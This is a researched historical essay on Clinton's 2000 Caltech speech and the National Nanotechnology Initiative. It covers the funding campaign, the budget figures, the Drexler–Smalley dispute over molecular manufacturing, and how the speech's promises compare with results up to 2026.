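# Clinton's 2000 Caltech Speech and the National Nanotechnology Initiative as a Precedent for AI Policy

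## From Feynman's lecture to Clinton's speech, 1959 to 2000

The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) is a United States government programme that coordinates research on structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, about the size of a molecule. President Bill Clinton proposed the programme on 21 January 2000 in a speech at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and its funding began in fiscal year 2001. The NNI has no budget of its own. Agencies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Defense pay for the research from their own budgets. Public investment had reached about $40 billion by 2023, according to *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years* (Roco, 2023).

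The speech has since become a precedent in arguments about how governments should treat artificial intelligence, but the lesson people draw from it depends on which question they ask. Politicians may have oversold nanotechnology even if the research paid off. Whether anyone tested the idea that had made the word famous, the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to manufacture things with molecular machines, is a separate question. These questions are easy to confuse because, by 2000, people were using "nanotechnology" for two different things.

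### A lecture and a word

On 29 December 1959, the Caltech physicist Richard Feynman gave an after-dinner talk, *Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, to members of the American Physical Society. Feynman (1959) began by calculating that the Encyclopaedia Britannica would fit on the head of a pin if it were shrunk 25,000 times, with each dot in its printed pictures still about 32 atoms across. He estimated that all the world's books, 24 million volumes, held about 10<sup>15</sup> bits. If they were stored as code instead of print, with a block of 5 × 5 × 5 atoms for each bit, they would fit into a cube a two-hundredth of an inch wide, the size of the smallest speck of dust the eye can make out.

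Feynman then discussed computers with wires 10 to 100 atoms thick, which might have enough parts to recognise a face, and tiny movable machines. He passed on a friend's idea of a mechanical surgeon small enough to swallow, which Soft Machines' *Re-reading Feynman* treats as the start of the medical nanobot. He also asked what would happen if we could arrange atoms one by one the way we want them, "within reason, of course", because some arrangements are chemically unstable. Pangrle's *Thinking Small* quotes both the question and this limit.

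Feynman was arguing about what the laws of physics allow. Toumey (2008), in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, counts five places where Feynman told the audience he did not know how to do what he was describing. One listener remembered that most of the room thought Feynman was trying to be funny.

Feynman's talk had little influence on the science that followed, though histories of nanotechnology often begin with it. The scanning tunnelling microscope opened the field by mapping the individual atoms on a surface with a very fine needle that passes over them. Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, filed a patent on the microscope in 1980 and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1986. In 1989 Don Eigler, at an IBM laboratory in California, found that he could drag atoms with the needle, and he and Erhard Schweizer spelled out "IBM" in 35 xenon atoms on a cold nickel surface.

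For *Apostolic Succession*, Toumey (2005) asked these scientists whether Feynman had inspired them. Rohrer replied that neither he nor Binnig had heard of the lecture until their microscope was well established. Eigler had read it years earlier and felt a strong affinity when he reread it, but he denied that it had shaped the technical side of his work. Famous scientists have some reason to remember their ideas as their own, but citation counts support their accounts. The printed lecture, Feynman's *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960), drew three citations in the 1960s and four in the 1970s. It did not reach ten in a single year until 1992, so it became a founding text only after the field was established.

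Drexler did more to make the word known. In a 1981 paper he argued that chemists could learn to design proteins that work as machines, and that those machines could build better ones. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) extended the idea to "assemblers", hypothetical molecular machines that would guide chemical reactions to build almost any object, including, in early versions, copies of themselves. McCray's *Will Small be Beautiful?* (2005), a history of how the NNI won its funding, credits Drexler and his allies with bringing the subject to policy makers' attention. In June 1992 Drexler told a Senate hearing led by Al Gore, soon to be vice president, that controlling matter molecule by molecule could support cleaner and more efficient manufacturing than any then known. Gore already knew the Feynman lecture and was enthusiastic. Many scientists scorned Drexler's ideas, and one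 critic called them "nanoreligion".

By the mid-1990s, Drexler's readers took nanotechnology to mean molecular manufacturing, the building of products by machines that place reactive molecules with atomic precision. Most laboratory scientists took it to mean making and studying structures so small that they behave differently from the same material in bulk, such as carbon nanotubes or the specks of semiconductor called quantum dots. (The Japanese engineer who coined the word in 1974 was writing about precision machining.) The government adopted the laboratory meaning. In 1999, Roco and his colleagues proposed defining nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at about 1 to 100 nanometres, where unusual properties make new uses possible. That definition includes much of chemistry and materials science and does not require an assembler.

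Both camps appealed to Feynman. Toumey points out that Drexler could cite Feynman's wish to "build a billion tiny factories". Officials preferred his line about arranging atoms.

### The campaign inside government

Mihail Roco started the NNI and later wrote the retrospective on its first twenty years. A Romanian-born mechanical engineer, he joined NSF in 1990 and soon had a small programme there on making nanoparticles, with about $3 million. Roco (2007), in *National Nanotechnology Initiative*, recalls that he first had to overcome a suspicion that the field was of limited relevance and full of "pseudoscientific" claims. In November 1996 he brought together a small group of officials and researchers, including Stan Williams of Hewlett-Packard and the Berkeley chemist Paul Alivisatos, to work out a research agenda, though they did not expect much new money.

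They did have a good argument in foreign competition. The group's worldwide survey found that Japan and European governments were already paying for comprehensive programmes, while American spending, about $115 million in 1997, was scattered across a dozen agencies. McCray explains that after the Cold War, economic competition replaced defence as the standard reason for Congress to fund basic science, and nanotechnology suited the new reason well. In 1998 the White House made the group a formal interagency committee.

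Roco made his pitch at the White House science office on 11 March 1999 (his 2023 article gives 10 March). He had ten minutes, and he asked for half a billion dollars in fiscal year 2001. The agenda had two other topics, but the discussion of nanotechnology lasted about two hours. His listeners included Neal Lane, Clinton's science adviser, and Thomas Kalil, an economic aide to the president. Lane needed little persuading. In 1998, the year he left his post as NSF director for the White House, he had told Congress that nanoscale science was the field most likely to produce tomorrow's breakthroughs.

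McCray writes that nanotechnology had beaten its rivals by the end of the meeting, but by Roco's own account the meeting agreed only to consider it as a national priority. Roco says that more than two dozen other topics were competing for the same slot and that few experts gave nanotechnology even a small chance.

Lane and Kalil then ran what *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (Lane and Kalil, 2005) calls "an active campaign". They told the science agencies that they would fight for any request for more nanoscale money than the budget office had advised. They also lobbied senior White House staff and worked with researchers to pick a set of "ambitious but plausible grand challenges" that "would be easy to communicate to the public", such as storing the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube and detecting tumours too small for the eye to see.

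Both examples appeared in Clinton's speech, but officials had chosen them months earlier, in part because listeners would remember them. Lane and Kalil were asking for larger budgets in their article, so one would expect them to stress that the goals were plausible. Their remark that the goals were easy to communicate is more revealing, because they had no need to make it.

They also argued that nanotechnology might matter as much as the steam engine or the transistor, that it would train young scientists, and that companies would not pay for work with such a long horizon. Another argument, which had little to do with nanotechnology itself, was that budgets for physics, chemistry and engineering had fallen behind those for biomedicine, and a programme built on those three fields would help them catch up. Lane and Kalil acknowledge that targeted initiatives caught the president's imagination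 and made the general case for research spending more tangible.

The chemist Richard Smalley made several of these points to a House committee on 22 June 1999. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, hollow molecules of 60 carbon atoms, and was ill with cancer when he testified. He tied nanoscale research to better medicine and told the members that it was "intrinsically small science", which would support individual researchers across the country rather than one or two giant laboratories. He said someone should plant a flag and declare that the country was going there. Smalley had once handed out Drexler's books to decision-makers at his university, but within a few years of the hearing he became Drexler's best-known opponent.

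Later in 1999, a brochure titled *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom* went to 30,000 organisations. In November the White House budget office recommended nanotechnology as its only new research initiative for fiscal year 2001, and on 14 December the president's council of science advisers endorsed it. Officials then told Roco's group not to talk to the press until the president had spoken.

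### The speech

Clinton went to Caltech because he was already going to Los Angeles. Physics Today (2000) reported that he had party fundraisers there in January, and that his chief of staff, John Podesta, urged him to set aside an hour for a science speech at a nearby university, with Caltech among the candidates. A White House science aide and a speechwriter put the text together over two chaotic days and nights, and the writing continued aboard the plane.

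Nanotechnology took up only two short paragraphs of the speech, fewer than 200 words in all. Clinton announced a $2.8 billion increase in civilian research funding, including $1 billion for the National Institutes of Health and $675 million for NSF. He also talked about the internet, the human genome, efficient cars and climate change. The increase he wanted for nanotechnology was about $225 million, compared with some $600 million for information technology, though Lane and Kalil call the NNI the centrepiece of the package.

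In those two paragraphs Clinton described nanotechnology as "the ability to manipulate matter at the atomic and molecular level", a phrase broad enough for both Drexler's readers and laboratory chemists to accept. He quoted Feynman's question about arranging atoms one by one, but didn't name the lecture and left out Feynman's qualifier, "within reason". He pointed to the backdrop, a picture of the Western Hemisphere drawn in gold atoms. He asked the audience to imagine materials with ten times the strength of steel and a fraction of the weight, the Library of Congress stored in a device the size of a sugar cube, and the detection of tumours only a few cells in size. He added that some of these goals would take 20 or more years, which was why the federal government had to pay for the research.

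These promises are better founded than their reputation suggests. The sugar cube is less ambitious than its source in Feynman's lecture, where a speck of dust holds information about a million times more densely, if the cube is a centimetre wide. None of the three promises needs an assembler. McCray nonetheless finds traces of Drexler's utopia in the speech, and there is better evidence for them in the fact sheet the White House released the same day, *National Nanotechnology Initiative: Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution* (2000). Its list of possible breakthroughs includes making products "from the bottom-up" out of atoms and molecules, with less material and less pollution, which is close to what Drexler had told Gore in 1992. It also includes transistors and memory chips improved by factors of millions.

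Near the end of the speech, Clinton warned about the dangers of science. He said that insurers could use genetic information to deny people cover, that someone might clone a human being, and that information technology could produce "disturbingly detailed profiles" of what people do online. He did not list nanotechnology among the dangers. The omission may have been deliberate, since Roco recalls being advised, before his 1999 pitch, to be cautious with the media about nanotechnology's risks. The plan did, however, set aside $28 million for ethical, legal and social questions together with workforce training. The public argument about the risks began in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that self-replicating assemblers might destroy the biosphere.

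The speech survives in two versions. The official transcript, Clinton's *Remarks at the California Institute of Technology in Pasadena, California* (2000), mistakenly attributes the question about atoms to "Caltech's own Richard Symonds". The prepared text, Clinton's *Remarks on Science and Technology Investments* (2000), has "Richard Feynman", with a note on how to pronounce it. Clinton may have stumbled, or the transcriber may have misheard. Later writers mostly print the right name without comment. Physics Today took several of its quotations from the prepared text, including a line about "first light" on the new millennium that Clinton reworded when he spoke.

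Clinton's famous promise of "molecular computers the size of a tear drop" with the power of the fastest supercomputers comes from his State of the Union address, six days after the Caltech speech. In that address he also repeated the promise of materials ten times stronger than steel. At Caltech he had acknowledged that some of the goals would take two decades or more, but in the State of the Union he said that researchers would bring these things "soon". If hype includes promising results sooner than the evidence supports, the State of the Union is a better example of it than the Caltech speech.

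The Caltech audience applauded the budget figures in Clinton's speech, and the president of the University of California called it "just fantastic". Even the Republicans who ran the relevant House committees were friendly, though they wanted to see how the spending would fit with tax relief and paying down the debt.

### The request and what Congress provided

Clinton had announced a request. A president asks for money and Congress decides, agency by agency, how much to provide. His "$500 million" was also a rounded total, and more than half of it was not new, because the agencies were already spending $270 million a year on work of this kind. The fact sheet proposed to raise that to $497 million. A correction at the foot of its table puts the Energy Department's share at $94 million, not $96 million, which makes the true request $495 million. The version on the White House website, the White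 House's *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), still carries the uncorrected figure. (McCray gives the whole $227 million increase to NSF, whose share was $120 million.)

The initiative met resistance in Congress. In the spring, Patricia Dehmer of the Energy Department warned scientists at a meeting that it faced a very tough battle and that earlier initiatives had failed for lack of "buzz" on Capitol Hill, the American Physical Society reported. Senator Christopher Bond, who chaired the panel that set NSF's budget, doubted that the agency could manage so much money so quickly. As late as August, only the Defense Department had secured its share, according to Nextgov's *No full loaf for nanotechnology* (2000). Legislators had at first cut most of the Energy Department's money, and lobbying by scientists helped restore it.

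The final figures in Nextgov's *Congress gives nod to nanotechnology* (2000) add up to $423 million. Lane and Kalil give $422 million, as does Roco's *National Nanotechnology Initiative and a Global Perspective* (2002); the $1 million difference is in the NASA figure. But McCray writes that Congress approved $465 million, and a later White House budget table, *Selected Interagency R&D Efforts*, lists a 2001 total of $464 million. A breakdown by agency clearly shows where the gap is.

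| Agency ($ million) | 2000 spending | 2001 request | Congress, late 2000 (Nextgov) | 2001 "actual" (White House) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Science Foundation | 97 | 217 | 150 | 150 |
| Defense | 70 | 110 | 110 | 125 |
| Energy | 58 | 94 | 93 | 88 |
| National Institutes of Health | 32 | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 8 | 18 | 10 | 33 |
| NASA | 4 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
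| Environmental Protection Agency and Justice | – | – | – | 6 |
| Total (2000 as published, with rounding) | 270 | 495 | 423 | 464 |

NSF, the lead agency, took nearly all of the cut but still received about 50% more than the year before. Its figure is the same in the last two columns. Nearly all of the extra $41 million comes from the standards institute, which went from $10 million to $33 million, and from Defense, with a further $6 million from two agencies that were not in the original request. The most likely explanation is a difference in which projects the agencies counted, since the NNI has no separate line in the federal budget. The budget office drew up a definition to guide this counting, according to the National Academies. If so, Congress provided $422 million or $423 million for the initiative in late 2000, and the agencies later reported $464 million as nanotechnology. Roco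 gives a still higher total, $489 million, because he adds $25 million that Congress directed to particular Defense projects.

Federal spending on nanotechnology had risen by more than half in a year, whichever total is used. On 17 January 2001, three days before Clinton left the White House, the last of the agencies signed the agreement to fund a small coordinating office.

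## How the money went to materials science and not molecular manufacturing, 2000 to 2006

The agencies divided the $464 million they reported for 2001 into five categories, none of which was molecular manufacturing. They put $149 million under "grand challenges" (research aimed at named long-term goals), $144 million under fundamental research, $78 million under centres and networks, $76 million under laboratories and instruments, and $17 million under training and studies of nanotechnology's social effects. These figures come from *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers*, the National Research Council's 2002 review of the initiative.

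Nothing in the official definition kept Drexler out. A machine for positioning molecules would have qualified as research at 1 to 100 nanometres. So did a great deal else, and each agency chose projects that suited its own mission. NSF put more than half of its $150 million into fundamental research, a heading meant to support individual scientists and small groups. Defense put nearly half of its $123 million into grand challenges. (The White House table gave Defense $125 million, apparently by including $2 million that the Council lists under Agriculture.)

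By 2006 the agencies were also classifying their plans by field of research. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) gives the breakdown.

| Research area, planned for 2006 | $ million | Share | Largest funder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Devices and systems | 244 | 23% | Defense |
| Fundamental phenomena and processes | 234 | 22% | National Science Foundation |
| Nanomaterials | 228 | 22% | Defense |
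| Major facilities and instruments | 148 | 14% | Energy |
| Societal dimensions | 82 | 8% | National Science Foundation |
| Measurement and standards | 71 | 7% | National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| Nanomanufacturing | 47 | 4% | National Science Foundation |
| Total | 1,054 | 100% | National Science Foundation |

"Materials science" is a loose description of where the money went, since materials received about a fifth of it and devices slightly more. The smallest item, nanomanufacturing, covered ways of making nanoscale products reliably and cheaply in factories, not Drexler's molecular manufacturing, despite the similar name.

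Official language was closer to Drexler's ideas than the spending was. The list of grand challenges began with "nanostructured materials by design", and the Council described the aim as materials "correct at the atomic and single-molecule level". The planners named "nanorobotics" as a subject for joint work by NSF, NASA and the Energy Department. For some time after 2006 they promised measurements that would provide "a blueprint for the development of nanomachines".

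The initiative's published budgets show no molecular manufacturing programme that it could have turned away from, as people sometimes say it did. A single grant could still be hidden under one of the broad headings. The most likely recipient is Zyvex, a Texas company that James Von Ehr founded in 1997 to develop molecular nanotechnology. The Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *S. 189, 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2006), shows that Von Ehr told senators in May 2003 that an award from the standards institute had been instrumental to the company. However, the award was for assembling silicon micromachines, whose parts are on the order of a thousand times larger than small molecules.

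### What Drexler was proposing

Drexler summarised his plan in an exchange of letters with Richard Smalley, the Nobel chemist who had testified for the initiative in 1999. Baum (2003) introduced the letters for the magazine Chemical & Engineering News in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

In the plan's first stage, chemists design molecules, such as proteins, that assemble themselves into simple machines working in liquid. These machines hold reactive molecules in position so that they react only at a chosen site. Control is crude at first, but engineers use these machines to build others that give them more control, and repeat the process until they can build a "nanofactory" that fits on a desktop. Its smallest devices join molecules into parts, and conveyors carry the parts to larger devices that assemble them into products big enough to hold, all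 under computer control. A nanofactory could make another nanofactory, but Drexler insisted that it would contain no swarms of roaming, self-copying robots.

In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a solvent collide at random, and the chemist relies on some sites being more reactive than others. In Drexler's "mechanosynthesis", a machine would bring the molecules together at a chosen point. To deposit carbon, for example, a device would insert a reactive carbon group into a strained double bond, twist it by 90 degrees to break one bond, and pull to break the last one, leaving the carbon behind.

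Drexler calculated that such steps could run about a million times a second and be as reliable as the switching in a computer. He also argued that a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often, so a factory made of such parts would produce a million times as much for its weight. The full analysis is in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT.

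Drexler also wrote that molecular manufacturing could not come from "a collection of uncoordinated science projects". It needed engineers to design a whole system and then develop parts that would work together. The NNI was much closer to a collection of science projects. It could pay for research on many of the technologies needed, such as protein engineering and moving atoms with a microscope needle, and Drexler agreed that this research was progress towards his goal. But no agency in the NNI was responsible for combining these technologies into a system.

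### Smalley's objections

Smalley said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 started his interest in nanotechnology. By 1997 he was telling audiences about two problems with assemblers, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". He explained them that year to Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. When a machine adds an atom to a structure, the atoms around it move too. Smalley estimated that up to 20 atoms are involved, each able to move in three directions, so the machine must control up to 60 motions at once.

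Four years later he made the argument to a much larger readership in Scientific American. *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* asked how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and answered "never". Finney (2001) copied passages containing the core of the argument to a mailing list. He argued that to control the reaction completely, the assembler would need a separate arm for every atom involved. The arms are themselves made of atoms, so their fingers are too fat to all fit in the region, about a nanometre across, where the reaction takes place. The fingers are also too sticky, because an atom may cling to the finger that carries it and not come off in the right place.

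Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such a machine. An assembler would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so no fingers would be needed to hold each atom. Enzymes position molecules this way, and so do ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins.

Drexler was right about the fingers. Smalley's argument rules out a machine that grips every atom separately, but ribosomes carry out precise chemistry in every living cell without doing so. Smalley had allowed for this in 1997, when he said that with a catalyst or enzyme at the end of the finger, "I think you can do it". He already doubted then that a universal assembler would bring endless abundance. Ribosomes link amino acids into chains, which does not show that a machine could build a computer or a block of diamond.

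Smalley next argued that enzymes work only in water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon. An assembler that used enzymes, he wrote, could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology", and one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to discover for centuries.

Smalley overstated how much enzymes depend on water. The National Research Council noted in 2006 that the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in watery surroundings. Drexler answered Smalley that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that chemists already make diamond and semiconductors by depositing them from a vapour. They do, but without steering each molecule into place, which was the part of Drexler's plan in doubt.

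Smalley's best argument came in his last letter. He wrote that if a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will react, but usually not in the way one wants. He had never seen a convincing case that the reactions that would work reliably were anything but "a very, very short list". Drexler answered that if one reaction fails, the designer picks different conditions or a different product. Engineers do work that way, but how much a nanofactory could make then depends on how long the list is, and neither man described an experiment that would determine its length. Smalley also claimed that by failing to supply a working strategy, Drexler had silently agreed that the idea could not work, which does not follow.

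### The study that Congress rewrote

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing, and in 2003 Congress came close to ordering one. Both chambers were working on bills to establish the initiative in law. On 9 April, Christine Peterson, who had co-founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler to prepare society for such technologies, spoke to the House Science Committee of molecular manufacturing without pollution. On 1 May, Representative David Wu of Oregon proposed that the National Academy of Sciences study whether it was feasible to manufacture materials and devices at the molecular scale. The committee adopted his amendment by voice vote, according to its report, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003).

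The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), as the committee sent it to the full House on 6 May, headed this clause "Study on Molecular Manufacturing". The reviewers were to examine the state of the technology, identify the main barriers, review relevant research and seek a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, they were to estimate when it might be possible on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda. According to NIH, the House passed the bill the next day by 405 votes to 19.

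The version that became law on 3 December, the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), replaces all this with a single sentence calling for a study of the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly" for making materials and devices at the molecular scale. It leaves out the barriers, the timetable and the research agenda. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into ordered structures without a machine to position each one, a process that living cells and chemists rely on every day. Foresight complained to Nanotechnology Now that someone had changed the wording at the last minute, and that nobody needed a study to find out whether self-assembly was feasible.

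Mark Modzelewski agreed with that last point, though he was on the other side. He spoke for the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group that had backed the bill. The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* reproduces his comments to the journalist James Pethokoukis. "Frankly, we already know what the bill asks for is possible," he said, though he thought the study could look at how far self-assembly might go. He said it might in principle touch on molecular manufacturing, but "knowing the parties influencing the study, I doubt it". He added that neither legitimate scientists nor, in the end, Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

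Modzelewski was a lobbyist with a stake in the matter, and he did not say who had made the change. But he had little reason to invent an admission that the study would answer a question already settled. His claim about Congress is weaker, since a House committee had adopted the original study without a recorded vote. Pethokoukis suggested that a clever drafter had replaced "self-replication" with "self-assembly", but the study clause in the House committee's text never mentioned replication. Self-replicating machines appeared in a separate study on safety and stayed there in the final Act, so Congress asked for advice on standards for them but not on whether anyone could build them.

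The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians thought they were investing in Drexler's vision, not in stain-free trousers. The House committee's report only partly supports this. The members wanted research on the social concerns raised by "molecular assembly technologies", but when they explained what the money was for, they mentioned computer chips, sunscreens already on sale and possible cancer treatments.

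### The National Research Council's answer

The study committee held a workshop in February 2005 and soon answered the question in the Act. Self-assembly was feasible, because manufacturers already used it to make membranes and simple medical sensors. The committee then chose to consider the broader question that Congress had dropped, whether factories could build complex products from molecular components.

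They began with the limits of self-assembly, which has no way of correcting mistakes. The chance of an error grows with the number of parts. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of joining wrongly, independently of the others, about 37% of objects with a million parts will be perfect, but fewer than one in 20,000 of those with ten million parts will be. Complex products therefore need another process to prevent or remove errors. Cells have such processes, and Drexler's machines would need them too.

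Some experiments had come close to parts of his plan. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and his colleagues used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. Joseph Lyding's group in Illinois had learned to remove single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, leaving a pattern that guides later reactions, and researchers in Australia used the method to place single phosphorus atoms in silicon. This work was slow and difficult. The committee estimated that industry would reach the scale of single atoms in about 40 years if the smallest features in mass-produced chips kept halving every five years.

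The National Research Council concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency that molecular manufacturing systems might eventually achieve "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in a laboratory, and calculating that a structure would be stable does not show how to build it. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to then-current studies of space elevators. Rockets reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison does not settle whether molecular manufacturing will work.

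The committee did not call molecular manufacturing impossible, as Smalley had, but it did not accept Drexler's performance figures either, so both camps could quote it. The core of Drexler's proposal was still untested, and the committee in effect recommended a modest programme of tests. It advised the government to fund researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory and to the long-term vision. It also wanted the field to define a few basic experiments critical to its long-term goals, and to outline proof-of-principle studies that would have immediate value if they succeeded.

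### Why the initiative left it out

Real doubts about whether molecular manufacturing was feasible are the most respectable explanation. Roco has recalled having to clear the field of a reputation for pseudoscience before anyone would fund it. Those doubts were a good reason not to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on nanofactories. But in 2003 Congress cancelled a study of whether nanofactories were feasible, and doubts about feasibility were a poor reason to do that.

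Fear of public alarm explains the events of 2003 better than it explains the initiative's original design. In his *Wired* essay of April 2000, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology were more dangerous than earlier technologies because their products might copy themselves. He proposed that scientists give up some lines of research. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of nanorobots, followed in 2002. Baum reports that Smalley thought such speculation threatened public support for nanotechnology. In his last letter to Drexler, Smalley described reading 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. But Joy's essay cannot explain the original design, because it appeared three months after Clinton's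 speech, when the initiative already had its shape and its budget request.

A third explanation is competition for grants and status. The Nanobot blog post *Clash of the Nanotech Titans* (2003) observed that the two men were also fighting over pride and reputation. In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher who later led Foresight, argues that once federal money was available, established scientists relabelled their existing work as nanotechnology and had strong reason to discredit the outsiders who had made the word valuable. He calls this the Machiavelli effect, after Machiavelli's remark that an innovator makes enemies of everyone who did well under the old order.

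There is good evidence for the relabelling. Officials told the National Research Council that 25 to 30% of the $140 million increase in 2002 came from reclassifying or reallocating existing agency spending. Modzelewski's remark about "the parties influencing the study" also suggests that insiders were protecting their field. But Hall was on the losing side of the quarrel, and his account makes the scientists sound more like latecomers than they were. Roco was funding nanoparticle research at NSF years before the initiative began.

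The coalition behind the programme best explains its original design. Lane and Kalil wanted more money for physics, chemistry and engineering, and a broad definition let nearly every laboratory in those fields apply. Gallo (2009), in *The Discursive and Operational Foundations of the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, traces this way of building support through the history of NSF. Since 1950 the agency has defended basic research by promising benefits to society, and has built a constituency by spreading grants, equipment and research centres among universities. The nanotechnology plan included all of these, with ten new centres and networks at about $3 million a year each. A single engineering project of the kind Drexler wanted would have served far fewer of the people whose support the initiative needed. The organisers therefore had reason to leave him out even if they felt no hostility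 towards him, and most of the recorded hostility dates from after 2000, when they had a programme to protect.

The government eventually returned to the subject. The Foresight Institute (2007) gathered papers for a roadmap to what it now called atomically precise manufacturing, on topics from mechanosynthesis to building with DNA. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later paid Zyvex's research company to refine a technique for removing hydrogen atoms from silicon, and the Energy Department funded some projects under the new name. These were small efforts on single steps of the plan, much closer to the experiments the Council had recommended than to the coordinated engineering programme Drexler had asked for.

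## What the initiative delivered against its promises, 2001 to 2026

At Caltech, Clinton said that some of the initiative's goals might take 20 years or more. Nearly 27 years later, engineers have made memory so dense that a sugar cube's volume of it could hold the text of the Library of Congress's printed collection. Whether anyone has made a material ten times as strong as steel at a fraction of the weight depends on which steel he meant. Doctors are still far from being able to detect tumours of only a few cells.

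### The sugar cube, the steel and the tumour

In 2000 Peter Lyman and Hal Varian at Berkeley estimated that the Library of Congress's printed collection held about 10 terabytes of text. The largest microSD cards on sale hold 2 terabytes and measure 15 × 11 × 1 mm, or 0.165 cubic centimetres. Six of them hold 12 terabytes and take up just under one cubic centimetre, which is smaller than most sugar cubes. The cards are too long to fit inside a one-centimetre cube, and nobody sells a cube that size with this capacity, but they store data densely enough for the collection to fit in that volume.

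In its fact sheet, the White House aimed for "multi-terabit memory capacity". A terabyte is eight terabits, so a single 2-terabyte card meets that target with 16 terabits. It is still much too small to fulfill the promise, because the Library's text needs about 80. The White House also called for a thousandfold gain in storage per unit of surface area. Flash memory has passed that, partly because manufacturers now stack hundreds of layers of memory cells on one chip.

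This success is recent. In December 2015 the Congressional Research Service still listed the sugar-cube device among nanotechnology's longer-term hopes, and the largest microSD card that year held 200 gigabytes. The success is also limited to text. The fact sheet promised the Library's "entire contents", which include thousands of terabytes of films, recordings and page images.

Clinton's second promise was a material with ten times the strength of steel at a fraction of the weight. Engineers measure tensile strength, the pulling force per unit area that a material can bear, in gigapascals. Ordinary structural steel breaks at about 0.5 gigapascals and the wire in suspension bridges at about 2, so the target is about 5 or 20 gigapascals, depending on which steel is used for comparison.

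Laboratory specimens pass both tests. In 2000 Min-Feng Yu and colleagues pulled single carbon nanotubes apart and measured strengths of 11 to 63 gigapascals, and in 2018 a group at Tsinghua University reported more than 80 gigapascals for small bundles a few centimetres long. The nanotube fibre that a few companies spin by the kilometre is far weaker. It typically breaks at a few gigapascals, because the tubes slide past one another before they snap.

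The strongest material that factories make in quantity is ordinary carbon fibre. The Japanese company Toray was selling fibre with a strength of about 6 gigapascals before Clinton spoke, and in 2023 it announced one of 8. Bare fibres therefore already met his promise if the comparison is with structural steel, though they lose about half their strength once they are set in resin. No one has yet met the promise if the comparison is with bridge wire. The initiative gets little credit for carbon fibres, which are several thousand nanometres thick and fall outside the official definition of nanotechnology. Roco nonetheless estimates that nanocomposites affected about 40% of American aeronautics revenue in 2020, up from 5% in 2000. The table row that gives this estimate is also labelled "carbon reinforced".

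The promise about cancer is the furthest from being met. CT scans can pick up lung nodules 2 or 3 mm across, but a tumour of that size contains at least a million cells. Some blood tests look for tumour DNA instead, but early tumours shed very little. In a large 2021 study, the Galleri test, which screens for many cancers at once, found about 17% of cancers at stage I and 90% at stage IV.

CellSearch, which American regulators cleared in 2004, can find a few cancer cells in a blood sample by pulling them out with magnetic nanoparticles coated with antibodies. As few as five cells in 7.5 millilitres affect the prognosis. But doctors use the test on patients whose cancer has already spread, rather than to detect tumours while they are small. The fact sheet proposed to detect cancer early with better contrast agents for MRI scans. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology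 Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) still describes nanoparticle contrast agents as a subject of research.

### The trillion-dollar forecast

In 2001 NSF also forecast that worldwide revenue from products that depend on nanotechnology to compete would reach $1 trillion by 2015. Citing surveys by the consulting firm Lux Research, Roco reports that revenue reached that level in 2013. NSF and the initiative's coordination office had paid part of the cost of the survey, according to PCI Magazine's *Market Report on Emerging Nanotechnology Now Available*. These agencies had the most to gain from a large number.

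Lux also made its own forecasts. The National Research Council discussed one in 2006, the National Nanotechnology Initiative repeated another on its website, and the Congressional Research Service cited a third.

| Forecaster | Year | Worldwide revenue forecast | Nearest later count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSF | 2001 | $1 trillion by 2015 | Over $1 trillion in 2013 |
| Lux Research | 2004 | $2.6 trillion by 2014 | Over $1 trillion in 2013 |
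| Lux Research | 2010 | $2.4 trillion by 2015 | Over $1 trillion in 2013 |
| Lux Research | 2014 | $4.4 trillion by 2018 | About $3 trillion in 2020 |

NSF's forecast compares well with these, but it came true partly because chipmaking, an existing industry, came to count as nanotechnology. Chipmakers had been shrinking their circuits since the 1960s, and in the early 2000s the smallest features fell below 100 nanometres, the upper limit of the official definition. By Roco's figures, chips with features below that limit brought in nothing in 2000, $90 billion in 2010 and about $350 billion in 2020.

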